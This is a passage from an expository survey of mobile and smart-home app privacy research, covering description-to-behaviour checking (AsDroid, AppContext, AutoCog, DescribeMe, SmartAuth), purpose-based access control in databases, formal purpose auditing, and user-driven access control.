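Many sensitive actions happen when the user is looking at something else. In Huang and colleagues' test, about half of the 743 functions that started one of these actions ran when a screen opened or an app started, and 39% ran when the user tapped something. The remaining 11% responded to events such as an incoming message or a timer, and usually had no screen.

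AsDroid treats missing on-screen text as a mismatch. That is reasonable for an unannounced text message, but much legitimate work also happens in the background. Huang and colleagues mention e-mail apps that regularly check for new mail. AsDroid may accept these checks if the app displays what it receives, but an app that uploads a nightly backup has nothing to display. FlowCog can still use the app's description when a flow has no screen, which brings back the problem of judging every use against the same text.

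*AppContext* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by not using text. It describes each sensitive action by the event that triggers it and any external conditions, such as the time of day, that control whether it goes ahead. MoonSms, a greetings app, follows the pattern in Xie's slides. It sends a text message when the user taps "Send", but also when the phone's signal strength changes at night, and when the app starts if at least 12 hours have passed since the last connection it recorded.

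Only the message the user sends is part of the app's advertised function. The other two messages go to a server the researchers confirmed was malicious. Yang and colleagues argue that malware has to act often enough to be worthwhile but not so often that someone notices, and that this produces unusual combinations of events and conditions.

To find these combinations, AppContext traces each sensitive call back to the outside event that triggered it, even if the path runs through several components of the app. It then identifies the conditions along that path that depend on the surroundings. A support vector machine learns from labelled examples which combinations are malicious. In a test on 202 malicious and 633 benign apps, AppContext caught 192 of the malicious apps, a recall of 95%. Its precision was 87.7%, which implies about 27 false alarms.

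AppContext can therefore judge an action that no screen explains, but it does so by estimating whether the action resembles those of known malware. An advertising library that reads the location whenever the user opens the app may not resemble them. AppContext may also have trouble with iCalendar, where the trigger is an ordinary tap and the condition is a counter inside the app. AsDroid catches that case because the tap has nothing to do with text messages.

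### What privacy policies and code can explain

A description can also omit information that the developer discloses elsewhere. In *Revisiting the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android applications*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2016) checked AutoCog's warnings against apps' privacy policies and code. They went back to judging permissions for the whole app, but with more evidence.

TAPVerifier looks in the policy for sentences about collecting, storing, using or sharing data. It recognises them by 109 verbs and nine sentence patterns, such as "we would collect your location information", and ignores sentences such as "you can contact us". On 100 policies, it found these sentences with 98.2% precision and 97.7% recall. It then matches the data mentioned in these sentences to permissions with ESA, the Wikipedia-based method that AutoCog uses. This step was less accurate. For example, it matched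 "credit card number" to the storage permission because of its similarity to "SD card".

The researchers ran AutoCog on 1,197 randomly chosen apps with an English privacy policy. They counted a warning as a false positive if the app's own policy mentioned the data, the policy of a third-party library in the app mentioned it, or the app's code never used the permission. The table gives the share of AutoCog's warnings that each kind of evidence removed. A dash means the researchers reported no removals.

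| Permission | Warnings | App's policy | Library policies | Unused in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRITE_SETTINGS | 74 | 8.1% | – | 52.7% |
| READ_CONTACTS | 98 | 26.5% | 55.1% | 16.3% |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 89 | 5.6% | 1.1% | 27.0% |
| WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | 582 | 18.7% | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| WRITE_CONTACTS | 53 | 32.1% | – | 11.3% |
| ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION | 243 | 21.0% | 62.5% | 22.6% |
| CAMERA | 201 | 14.9% | – | 40.8% |
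| RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED | 184 | – | – | 15.8% |
| GET_ACCOUNTS | 463 | 6.3% | – | 50.5% |
| READ_CALENDAR | 31 | 19.4% | – | 45.2% |
| ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION | 203 | 19.7% | 65.5% | 19.2% |

Yu and colleagues summarise these results by reporting that policies and code remove 8.1% to 65.5% of false positives. The lower figure is for apps' own policies and warnings about WRITE_SETTINGS, and the upper one is for library policies and warnings about precise location. Several values in the table are below 8.1%. Both figures are shares of all AutoCog's warnings, not of its false positives. The researchers did not establish how many of the warnings were false positives.

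Across all 11 permissions, the apps' own policies removed 14% of the 2,221 warnings, library policies 17% and unused permissions 27%. These percentages can't be added because some warnings fall into more than one group. For precise location, for example, the three groups total 212 warnings, but AutoCog issued only 203.

The differences between permissions mostly reflect what privacy policies cover. Advertising libraries often collect locations, so their policies mention location. Developers have no reason to mention in a policy that an app starts when the phone boots. Many policies mention accounts, but this usually refers to registering with the developer's service, not reading the list of accounts on the phone.

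Whether these warnings were false depends on what a warning is for. AutoCog flagged a yoga app from Daily Workout Apps because nothing in its description explained its location permission. TAPVerifier cancelled the warning because the privacy policy stated that the developer might collect "geographical data such as zip code, area code and location". That sentence discloses the collection but doesn't explain why a yoga app needs it. AutoCog was right about the description, and someone who had read only the description would still be surprised that the app might collect their location.

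Library policies are even weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that TAPVerifier doesn't check which library uses the data, so it can accept one library's policy as justification for collection by another. It also doesn't distinguish reading from writing, so it can accept a policy about reading contacts as justification for permission to change them.

The third group consists of overprivileged apps. If an app's code never uses the location, the app isn't tracking anyone, so the warning is false as a report of malware. But under the principle of least privilege, this is the clearest case for removing the permission. If the permission stays, a later update could start using it, as the iRecorder update did with permissions the app already had. In 2018 the researchers published an extended version of the work, *Enhancing the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android Apps with Privacy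 Policy*.

### Writing the description from the code

*Towards Automatic Generation of Security-Centric Descriptions for Android Apps* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2015) presents DescribeMe, a system that writes a second description from an app's code instead of checking the developer's description against the code. An app store could show this second description below the developer's own.

DescribeMe first builds a graph of the app's sensitive function calls and the data that passes between them. For each call, it records the trigger, any fixed values such as a web address, and any conditions. It includes only conditions that users can observe, such as a tap on a particular button, a locked screen or the time of day.

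These graphs can be very large, so DescribeMe looks for groups of calls that often occur together. For example, an app that reads a location usually calls one function for the location and two more for its latitude and longitude, and one phrase can cover all three. The researchers found these groups by analysing 1,000 popular apps. They wrote a subject, verb and object by hand for each of 306 sensitive functions and 103 groups, and DescribeMe assembles these into sentences.

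The result for one app was that it retrieves the user's phone number and sends data to the network, "depending on if the user selects the Button 'Confirm'". The developer's description mentioned none of this. The permission list showed that the app could access the phone's status and the Internet, but not that it used the first to get the number and the second to send it.

Zhang and colleagues tested DescribeMe on 65 small programs with known behaviour, designed for checking analysis tools. It described 55 correctly, left out behaviour in six and made false statements about four. The test did not include code that an app loads while running or code outside Android's usual format, where malware can hide its actions. In a user study, the researchers found that the descriptions were readable and helped people avoid malware and apps that violated their privacy.

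When a description is written from the code, the developer controls almost none of the wording except button labels such as "Confirm". But the description can't be used as a statement of intent to check the code against, because it will match any behaviour the analysis finds, including spying. The user still has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable, and the code on the phone doesn't show what the company will do with the number after receiving it.

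## Purpose-based access control

A map app reads the phone's location to give directions, and its developer may also use it to choose advertisements. Android's location permission covers both uses. To address this problem, database researchers proposed that a company store personal data together with the purposes for which it may use the data, and that the database refuse requests made for any other purpose.

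Under purpose-based access control, every request for data comes with a purpose, and the database compares it with the purposes attached to the data. A request for navigation and a request for the same data for advertising can therefore get different answers. This is difficult because the database has to know the real purpose of each request.

### Hippocratic databases

In the early 2000s, websites could publish their privacy policies in a machine-readable format called P3P, and a browser could compare a policy with its user's preferences. Like an app description, such a policy was only a promise, because P3P could not make a company's own systems follow it. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that the database itself enforce the policy. The name comes from the Hippocratic oath, in which physicians swear to keep silent about what they learn from patients.

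Researchers at IBM drew ten principles from privacy laws and guidelines. Under these principles, a database should record the purposes for which it holds personal data, and the people the data describes should have consented to those purposes. It should collect and keep only the data those purposes require, and run only queries that fit them. The other principles cover disclosure to outsiders, accuracy, security, people's access to their own data, and proof of compliance.

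Their example is an imaginary online bookshop called Mississippi. Alice wants the shop to delete her data once her purchase is complete, while Bob likes having an account and getting recommendations. The shop therefore stores Alice's records with the purpose "purchase" and Bob's with "purchase", "registration" and "recommendations". Two other tables list, for each purpose and type of data, which employees and programs may read the data, which outside companies may receive it, and how long the shop may keep it.

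Anyone who queries the database has to name a purpose. The database then does three things:

1. It checks whether this person may make queries for that purpose.
2. It checks whether this person may read each requested type of data for that purpose.
3. It hides all records that don't carry the purpose. A query for recommendations can therefore use Bob's book orders but not Alice's.

Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, asks for credit card numbers and gives "purchase" as the purpose. The second check stops her, because only the program that charges customers may read card numbers. She then asks for the e-mail addresses of all registered customers. Customer service regularly uses these addresses to answer questions about orders, so this query passes every check.

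Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a component that compares a query's results with those of past queries for the same purpose. Customer service might normally read fewer than 1,000 records a day, and only those of customers with open orders. Mallory's query would depart from both patterns.

Another component looks for access rights that nobody uses. If customer service never reads shipping addresses, the component suggests withdrawing that access. Stowaway looked for the same fault in apps but had only their code to analyze, whereas a check on a database can also use a record of past queries.

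This design was a sketch, which the researchers called a strawman. LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues later enforced privacy rules for individual cells of a table in *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases*, and found that this reduced speed only slightly.

### The purpose tree and the compliance rule

The bookshop's purposes form a flat list. In practice, some purposes include others, as marketing includes both e-mail offers and sales calls. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, therefore use a purpose tree, with general purposes at the top and more specific ones below them. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, apply the same idea to ordinary database tables and define its parts as follows:

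- The access purpose, AP, is the purpose for which someone requests the data.
- The intended purpose, IP, belongs to the data. It consists of a set of allowed purposes, AIP, and a set of prohibited purposes, PIP.
- AIP↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree.
- PIP↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

The purposes for which the database will release the data are:

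`IP* = AIP↓ − PIP↕`

An access purpose complies with the intended purpose if and only if:

`AP ∈ IP*`

An allowance therefore spreads only downwards, while a prohibition spreads in both directions and wins any conflict. A tree with five purposes for location data shows the effect:

```
General
├── Navigation
└── Marketing
    ├── Advertising
    └── Market research
```

Suppose a user allows General and prohibits Advertising. AIP↓ contains all five purposes. PIP↕ contains Advertising and the two purposes above it, Marketing and General. Subtracting PIP↕ from AIP↓ leaves Navigation and Market research. A request for the user's location is therefore allowed for Navigation but denied for Advertising.

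A request to use the location for Marketing also fails, because Marketing includes the prohibited purpose, Advertising. Market research passes because it is neither above nor below Advertising in the hierarchy. A user who also objects to market research would have to prohibit Marketing as a whole.

Byun and Li get this last point wrong in one of their examples. The example allows direct marketing and prohibits direct marketing by e-mail, but the printed result leaves out marketing by telephone, which the formula would allow. This is probably a slip, but it shows that people can misjudge what a combination of allowances and prohibitions permits, even with a small tree.

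Byun and Li point out that prohibitions aren't strictly necessary, since the user in the example could allow only Navigation and Market research. They keep prohibitions because some rules are naturally expressed that way, such as a company's decision not to use children's data for marketing, and because listing the exceptions is often shorter than listing every allowed purpose.

The two versions are equivalent only as long as the tree stays the same. If the company later adds "Insurance pricing" directly under General, the user who allowed General has also allowed this new purpose without having heard of it, while the user who allowed only Navigation and Market research has not. Under this rule, the company can therefore extend someone's consent by editing the tree.

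### What the database checks

Byun and Li extend the database language SQL so that a query ends with its purpose, as in `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`. The database rewrites the query to include the compliance check and leaves out rows that fail it.

A purpose-based access control system has to check more than the data a query returns. For example, a shop might be allowed to give third parties its customers' names but not their incomes. A query for the names of all customers who earn more than 100,000 returns only names, but it reveals that everyone on the list has a high income. Byun and Li's system therefore also checks the data used in a query's conditions, and would not release these names.

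The check is fast because the database gives each purpose in the tree its own bit. In the location example, with the purposes in the order General, Navigation, Marketing, Advertising and Market research, the allowed set is 11111 and the prohibited set is 10110. Navigation is 01000, which overlaps with the allowed set but not the prohibited set, so it passes. Advertising is 00010, which overlaps with both, so it fails.

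In tests on tables with 100,000 rows, a tree of 14 purposes took hardly longer to check than a tree of five. Separate labels for every value added more overhead than one label per row, and they doubled the size of a table whose rows were very short. The researchers labelled all the data as available for every purpose and rewrote the queries by hand, so the tests measured only the overhead of checking.

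### Finding the real access purpose

Byun and Li discuss three ways to determine the purpose of an access request. The requester can state it, which they say requires complete trust in the requester. The company can register each program for one purpose, which works for simple programs but not for those that use data in several ways. Or the system can infer the purpose from context. For example, if someone in the shipping department uses a particular program during business hours to look up a customer's address, the purpose is probably shipping.

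They chose to have requesters state their purpose, but added a check on the requester's role. In their example, members of the e-mail marketing team may state the purpose "service updates" only if their job is to send such updates, and only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) also uses attributes of the user and the context to verify a purpose, and allows some uses only under certain conditions.

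The role check makes it harder to lie about purpose, since someone in the warehouse can't get data by claiming to work on marketing. But Mallory's query for e-mail addresses would still pass, because her job allows her to state the purpose she gives. A person's ordinary work is usually the most useful purpose to claim falsely, and the check doesn't prevent that.

If the system infers the purpose from role and context, a dishonest employee can misuse data without lying. A shipping clerk who looks up a former partner's address at ten in the morning, with the usual program, produces the same context as one who is sending a parcel. Tschantz, Datta and Wing made this objection to Byun and colleagues' model in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). A role permits actions that people can use for purposes unrelated to the role. Tschantz and colleagues accept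 that such a model suits some organisations, such as a hospital that lets physicians open any record because a refusal could be dangerous in an emergency. The hospital then has to check for abuse after the fact.

Evidence from past behaviour is harder to fake, but an employee who knows what normal behaviour looks like can imitate it. Mallory could copy the addresses of 900 customers with open orders every day and stay within both limits. The limits would also flag an honest employee who has to warn several thousand customers about a failed delivery. Tschantz and colleagues object that comparing a query with earlier ones can both miss misuse and flag legitimate queries, and doesn't explain what it means for a query to have a purpose.

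According to the University of Calgary thesis *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013), most of the literature treats purposes as labels with little or no meaning. A purpose tree can record that Advertising belongs under Marketing, for example, but not what people do when they advertise. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, by Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, ties purposes to workflows, the sequences of steps that people follow in their work. According to Tschantz and colleagues, someone still has to decide by intuition which workflows serve which purpose.

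### An action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan

Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible.

In one example, a hospital physician takes an X-ray of a patient and sends it for special analysis to a private practice that the physician owns. The hospital allows such referrals only for treatment, and an auditor wants to know whether this one was for treatment or for profit.

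Tschantz and colleagues ask whether the patient would have been worse off if the physician had left out the referral and changed nothing else. Requiring the referral to be necessary would be too strict. If the physician could reach a diagnosis either through the practice or with another kind of scan, neither would be necessary, but whichever the physician chose would be for treatment. The referral also doesn't have to succeed, since a test can serve a diagnosis and still fail.

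To calculate this, they use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone choosing a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. Each action has a reward, here its value for treatment, and a discount factor makes later rewards worth less. In their model, a diagnosis is worth 12 points, and taking or sending an X-ray is worth nothing in itself. In 90% of cases, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis. In the other 10%, only the private practice can make a diagnosis, and it succeeds 80% of the time.

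With a discount factor of 0.9, which is an illustrative choice, the physician's options once the X-ray is ready are worth:

| X-ray | Don't send it | Send it first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |

Sending an unclear X-ray to the practice is the best plan for treatment, even when the practice finds nothing, but sending a clear one only delays the diagnosis. If the hospital's log shows that the physician sent a clear X-ray, the auditor can conclude that the referral was not part of an optimal plan for treatment and therefore broke the rule.

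This verdict depends on the auditor's figures. The model assumes that every diagnosis is equally good. If the practice's diagnosis were worth 14 points instead of 12, sending a clear X-ray would be worth 12.6, and the same referral would become legitimate. Tschantz and colleagues say that the auditor should use a different model if the assumption is false, but the physician and the auditor may disagree about whether it is false.

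If the X-ray was unclear, the audit can't determine why the physician sent it, because a physician who wanted to treat the patient would send it and so would one who wanted the fee. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They add that the physician's entire plan could be the same for both purposes, but their own figures don't support this. Each referral earns the practice 9 points of profit, so a physician who cared only about profit would send the clear X-rays too. Over many patients, that pattern could reveal the profit motive, unless the physician was content to profit from only the unclear cases.

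Privacy policies contain two kinds of rule, and the method can prove breaches of one and compliance with the other. The first kind allows someone to use data *only for* a purpose such as treatment. If the log doesn't fit any optimal plan for treatment, the person broke the rule, but if it does fit, the person may still have had another motive. The second kind forbids using data *for* a purpose such as profit. If the log fits no plan for profit, the person obeyed the rule, but if it does fit one, the result is inconclusive.

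### Does the definition match ordinary usage?

The researchers asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge four stories about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist. The hospital's rule allowed this only for the purpose of treatment. The stories differed in what the case worker was planning and in whether the treatment worked. After removing people who had misread the stories, the researchers had answers from 187 participants:

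| Goal of the plan | Treatment worked | Said the case worker obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% |
| Reduce costs | Yes | 24% |
| Reduce costs | No | 17% |

Most participants judged by the plan rather than the result. This is good evidence against defining an action as being for treatment only if it helped. But the stories stated the plan and the questions drew attention to it, so participants may have given it more weight than usual. A real auditor also isn't told the case worker's goal.

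### From a purpose to a rule for access

An organisation can also use the planning method before anyone requests data. Tschantz and colleagues considered a regional database of medical records that physicians may read only for treatment. Reading the record of a patient who may never come is probably a worse use of time than studying medical literature, which helps with every patient.

They ran the calculation for various probabilities. If a given patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the physician, reading that patient's record was justified only if it improved the treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. A hospital could turn this into a simple rule, such as letting a physician open a record only if the patient is much more likely than average to need that physician. This approach uses the purpose to decide access, which matching words to permissions can't do.

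The calculation was slow, even for this simplified hospital. When the model covered the physician's last two actions, it had 1,088 states, and one check took up to 27 seconds on a small laptop. When it covered the last three, it had 16,250 states, and one check took up to 70 minutes.

The more basic limitation is that someone has to describe everything the person could have done, how likely each outcome was and how much it was worth. To pass the audit, people must also have chosen the best plan, although physicians get tired, forget things and make mistakes. Tschantz and colleagues concede that this standard is unrealistically high for people. A referral that fails the audit may therefore reflect poor judgement rather than a forbidden purpose.

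Later, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013) extended the definition from actions to the use of information, which is closer to what privacy policies restrict. In *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015) objected that earlier proposals either left the meaning of a purpose ambiguous or couldn't enforce it while a system was running. They used temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

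### What phone users think of a purpose

On a phone, the user would have to decide which purposes to allow. In *Expectation and Purpose* (2012), Lin, Amini and colleagues studied how people react to an app's use of data when they know the reason for it and when they don't.

The researchers studied the 100 most downloaded Android apps and four kinds of data: the phone's unique identifier, the contact list, GPS-based location, and network-based location. They found 134 combinations of an app and a type of data it used. They worked out why the apps used the data by combining what they knew about advertising networks with logs from TaintDroid, a tool that tracks personal data while an app runs.

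On Mechanical Turk, 179 Android users then looked at apps' descriptions and screenshots. For each combination, 20 people said whether they would expect the app to use the data, guessed why it did, and rated how comfortable they were with it, from −2 (very uncomfortable) to +2 (very comfortable). Another 20 were told the actual purpose and gave only the rating. For example, they learned that Toss It, a game about throwing paper into a bin, used their precise location for targeted advertising. The survey produced 5,360 valid responses.

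The table shows some of the least expected uses, with ratings from people who had not learned the purpose.

| App | Data | Expected the use | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest Flashlight | Phone identifier | 5% | −1.35 |
| Backgrounds HD Wallpapers | Contacts | 10% | −1.35 |
| Toss It | Network location | 10% | −1.15 |
| Angry Birds | Network location | 10% | −0.43 |
| Shazam | GPS location | 20% | −0.05 |

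Across all the combinations, people were much more comfortable with uses they expected (a correlation of 0.91), but they could still react differently to two equally unexpected uses. For each of the games Toss It and Angry Birds, only two of 20 people expected the app to use their network location, but people minded it much less from Angry Birds. With such small groups, the difference may be partly chance. People may also have trusted the better-known game more.

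Lin and colleagues conclude that telling users why an app needs data can ease their concerns, because most users have difficulty working out the reason themselves. One weakness of the comparison is that participants who weren't told the purpose also had to answer questions about their expectations before giving a rating, and failing to think of a reason may have made them more uneasy. Each participant also gave about 30 responses on average, so the 5,360 responses represent far fewer independent opinions.

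Even if the effect is real, comfort is a poor basis for granting access unless the stated purpose is true. The researchers worked out the purposes themselves, but a developer who supplied the purpose could choose a more comforting one. Elbitar and colleagues' results on the wording of permission requests suggest this risk.

### Inferring a purpose from code and traffic

Researchers therefore looked for evidence of purpose in material that developers don't write for users. In *Understanding the Purpose of Permission Use in Mobile Apps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) extract text features from an app's code and train a classifier to infer why the app uses sensitive data. One of their two methods examines only the code, without running the app.

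Names in a program's code can suggest why it uses a permission, because programmers choose names that remind them what each part does. Code that reads the location is probably for a local search if it belongs to a function called `findNearbyRestaurants`, and for advertising if it belongs to one called `loadTargetedAd`. Both functions call the same sensitive API and need the same permission.

MobiPurpose, presented in *Why Are They Collecting My Data?* (2018), applies the idea to network traffic. It classifies the purpose of an app's Internet requests using hints such as the words in the web address, along with outside knowledge about the app.

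Names in code are less likely to mislead than an app description, because programmers choose them for themselves and their colleagues and usually have no reason to deceive anyone. That would change if an app store began to approve or reject apps based on these names, since a developer can easily rename `loadTargetedAd` without affecting how the program runs. Many developers also remove this evidence without intending to deceive, by using tools that replace names with meaningless letters to make their code smaller or harder to copy.

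### One reading, two uses

Suppose a phone enforced the five-purpose tree, and a map app correctly gave Navigation as its purpose for reading the location. The phone would release the location, and the app could use it to plan a route. The app could then also pass the location to its advertising library without making a second request that the phone could refuse.

Byun and Li say that their model doesn't deal with such flows of information, since it controls only who gets the data and for what stated purpose, not what happens next. Tschantz and colleagues describe a method by Hayati and Abadi that follows the data inside a program. Programmers label both the data and the parts of the code with purposes, and the compiler rejects the program if data for one purpose can reach code for another. In the map app, it would reject the flow from navigation data to advertising code if the labels were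 correct. But this method also can't account for the circumstances in which the program acts.

Trusting the labels is a more serious problem for apps than for Mississippi, the imaginary bookshop. Mississippi is an honest company that wants to control a dishonest employee, so it has good reason to label its data correctly and investigate suspicious queries. With an app, the user may distrust the company itself. The company writes the app, runs the server, draws up the purpose tree and states the purpose of each request. If it wants to sell its users' locations, it can do so under a broad purpose such as "improving our services", and every request will pass the database's checks.

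## From warning the user to enforcing the inferred permissions

Qu and colleagues intended AutoCog's warnings to help developers improve their descriptions, users decide whether an app was too risky to install, and app markets screen the apps they offered. WHYPER and CHABADA are also advisory. In each case, a person reads the warning and decides what to do, so a wrong warning wastes a few minutes of that person's time, and a missing one leaves them no worse informed than before.

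The phone could instead act on the result itself, granting each permission that the description supports and refusing the others without asking the user. AutoCog checked a description in less than 4.5 seconds, which is fast enough for this, but its mistakes would take effect immediately.

### What each mistake costs

If the system misses a permission the app needs, part of the app stops working. For example, a voice recorder can't record if the system misreads its description. If the system grants a permission the app doesn't need, the user sees no difference.

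In its test, AutoCog missed support for a permission in 63 cases where human readers had found it in the app's description, and reported support in 58 cases where they had not. If a system enforced such inferences, the first error could block a permission the app needs, and the second could grant one it doesn't need. The harm depends on the app. A photo app without camera access is a nuisance, but an app that calls for help when someone falls may be useless without the user's location. An unneeded permission may never matter, or a later update may start to use it.

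People are also much more likely to notice when the system wrongly denies a permission than when it grants one that an app doesn't need. Users complain when a function breaks, and their complaints push operators to loosen the rules. Hardly anyone complains about an unneeded permission, so operators who adjust the rules in response to complaints will tend to grant too much over time.

### Refusing 56% of requests

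AutoCog's results show how often such a rule would have refused a request. The test covered 1,785 pairs of an app and a permission it declared.

| | Readers found support | Readers found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCog found support (grant) | 728 | 58 | 786 |
| AutoCog found none (refuse) | 63 | 936 | 999 |
| Total | 791 | 994 | 1,785 |

A phone that granted only the permissions AutoCog classified as supported by the app's description would have refused 999 of the 1,785 requests, or 56%. The share refused ranges from 36.5% for the microphone to 75% for GET_ACCOUNTS.

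In 936 of the 999 refusals, the human readers had found no support in the description either, so the 56% is not an error rate. A program that always agreed with the readers would have refused 994 requests, also 56%. Better language processing would therefore hardly reduce refusals, because most of them come from what developers leave out. Qu and colleagues say the readers' technical background may have helped them see implicit connections that average users miss. Ordinary users might have found support in even fewer descriptions.

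The 56% doesn't measure overprivilege either. The readers judged descriptions without examining code, so the table doesn't show which refused apps needed the permission. One refused app may save photos to the memory card without mentioning it, and would break without the storage permission. Another may have kept the permission from a test version and would work just as well without it. The 728 undisputed grants may include unneeded permissions too.

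In the apps that Yu and colleagues checked, 27% of AutoCog's warnings were about permissions that the app's code never used. If the same rate held for the 999 refusals, about 270 would have done no damage, and about 730 would have affected code that uses the permission. Some of that code would have belonged to advertising libraries, which few users would miss. The true split could be quite different, because the two samples contain different apps and a different mix of permissions.

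The total also depends on the sample. Qu and colleagues tested 150 apps for most permissions, but some permissions are much more common than others. Weighting each refusal rate by how many apps declared the permission in their 2013 collection raises the total to about 61%. They also left out three permissions that descriptions hardly ever explain. With those three included, a phone that followed the readers' labels would have refused 63% of requests.

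Nine in ten apps in the 2014 collection had at least one questionable permission, so a store would probably have to give developers time to rewrite their descriptions before enforcing the rule.

If phones granted only the permissions inferred from an app's description, many developers would add a sentence for every permission. This would make honest descriptions more informative, but developers would also be writing them to get access, and could learn from other apps which sentences work. Qu and colleagues argue that even average users would easily notice if a description didn't match what the app does. That may be true of visible functions, but if the phone grants permissions at installation, the app already has access by the time anyone notices.

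### SmartAuth: asking about the differences

*SmartAuth* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) enforces the permissions it infers for smart-home apps, which can operate lights, locks and other devices. But it uses the app's code as well as its description, and lets the user decide disputed cases.

When someone installs an app on Samsung's SmartThings platform, *Tyche* (2018) explains, the platform lists all the devices in the home that support the capabilities the app requests, and the user chooses which ones the app may use. SmartThings groups similar operations into one capability, so an app that needs to lock the door can also unlock it. *Tyche* proposes grouping operations by risk instead.

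*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* examined the code of 499 SmartThings apps and found that more than 55% were overprivileged, meaning they had rights their code didn't need, partly because of the platform's own design. The similarity to AutoCog's 56% is a coincidence, since that figure is the share of permission requests that app descriptions don't explain.

In Tian and colleagues' main example, an app turns on the coffee machine when someone takes a shower. Its code also unlocks the door. SmartAuth handles the app as follows:

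1. It analyses the source code to find the devices, conditions and actions. The code reads a humidity sensor and turns on a switch when the humidity passes a threshold. It also operates a lock.
2. It analyses the description with the Stanford Parser, as WHYPER and AutoCog do, and finds a condition (taking a shower) and an action (turning on the coffee machine).
3. It looks for links between the two. The code labels the sensor "bathroom" and the switch "coffee", so SmartAuth can connect humidity with the shower and the switch with the coffee machine. It finds nothing in the description that corresponds to unlocking the door.
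4. It creates an authorisation screen that presents the app's functions in the user's terms and warns about unexpected behaviour, here the control of the lock.
5. It turns the user's choices into a security policy, which an enhanced version of the platform enforces while the app runs.

The labels matter because the same kind of device can serve different purposes. A humidity sensor can detect a shower if it's in a bathroom, but not if it's in a greenhouse. On a phone, READ_CONTACTS always protects the same address book, but a smart home platform needs information about where a device is and what is plugged into it.

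Tian and colleagues see no need to notify users about behaviour that belongs to an app's advertised function, so SmartAuth's inference determines what users have to think about. If SmartAuth fails to connect the sensor with the shower, the user gets an unnecessary warning but can still allow the access and keep the coffee machine working. If it wrongly connects the lock with something in the description, the user gets no warning about the lock. Asking the user therefore makes missed needs much less harmful but gives little protection against needs that SmartAuth infers wrongly.

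The researchers checked SmartAuth's policies by hand and found no false negatives and 3.9% false positives, which they attribute to the limits of the language analysis. The lack of false negatives is encouraging for ordinary apps, but it doesn't show that the system would withstand an attack. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) argues that a malicious app could hide its real commands behind meaningless or misleading method and property names. It also criticises the code analysis for covering only some types of data.

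Tian and colleagues also ran a laboratory study with 100 participants. One group used SmartAuth and the other used the existing SmartThings screens. Participants chose one app from each of five pairs of similar apps, and one app in each pair had privileges that users would not expect. One pair was Lights Off, which turns off the lights after a period without motion or presence, and Darken Behind Me, which does so after a period without motion. Tian and colleagues report that people who used SmartAuth were significantly more likely to avoid the overprivileged apps.

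Caution was easy in this comparison because a safer app with nearly the same function was always available. Someone with an unusual device may find only one app for it and have to decide whether to give up the function. The study doesn't show how people decide in that case.

Analysing an app took 10.42 seconds on average, and the platform provider has to do it only once. None of the apps crashed under enforcement. When the researchers blocked all remote access, which they describe as the extreme case, 3.3% of apps lost functions. AutoCog's evaluation lacks this kind of direct evidence about broken functions. But the test covered only remote access, and it blocked all of it instead of enforcing the policies that SmartAuth infers.

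Another option is to ask the user while the app is running. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ContexIoT*, designed smart-home app permissions that take into account the context of an action. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* points out that their system needs users to take part in decisions at run time, which defeats much of the purpose of home automation. It may also fail because SmartThings gives each method only 20 seconds to finish, and a user who is asleep or at work is unlikely to answer in time. SmartAuth avoids this problem by settling the policy before the app runs.

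### Letting the user's action grant access

A user who taps a camera button wants the app to use the camera at that moment. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that the operating system treat this tap as the permission, so that it needs neither the app's description nor a separate dialog.

The system must ensure that the user knows what the button does. If the app draws the button, it can label a microphone control "Next page". The researchers therefore introduced access control gadgets, which are buttons and other controls for sensitive resources that the operating system provides and protects. When a developer places a camera gadget in an app and the user taps it, the system gives the app access to the camera. In her dissertation, Roesner first studies how to secure such embedded controls in general, because a permission granted through a control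 can be trusted only if the control can.

Course slides from the University of Washington (2018) report that 52% of 186 users in the researchers' study already believed that apps got access this way, and 68% wanted them to. Android 17's contact picker and its button for one-time access to precise location follow much the same principle.

User-driven access control avoids the errors of text analysis because a tap on a location gadget has one meaning. The system also does not have to work out in advance whether the app needs the location. An app that declares the permission carelessly gains nothing from it until the user taps the gadget. The user grants the right by using the function, so the asymmetry between broken functions and unneeded rights largely disappears for these uses.

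The approach works less well for uses that don't follow a tap. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* investigated how common these are. The researchers built AppTracer to observe apps as they run, and used it to examine how sensitive accesses in 150 popular apps relate to button clicks, page changes and other interactions. They also surveyed users about which accesses they would expect. They concluded that a click can count as authorisation, making some permission requests unnecessary, but that the system should ask separately about accesses not directly linked to an interaction.

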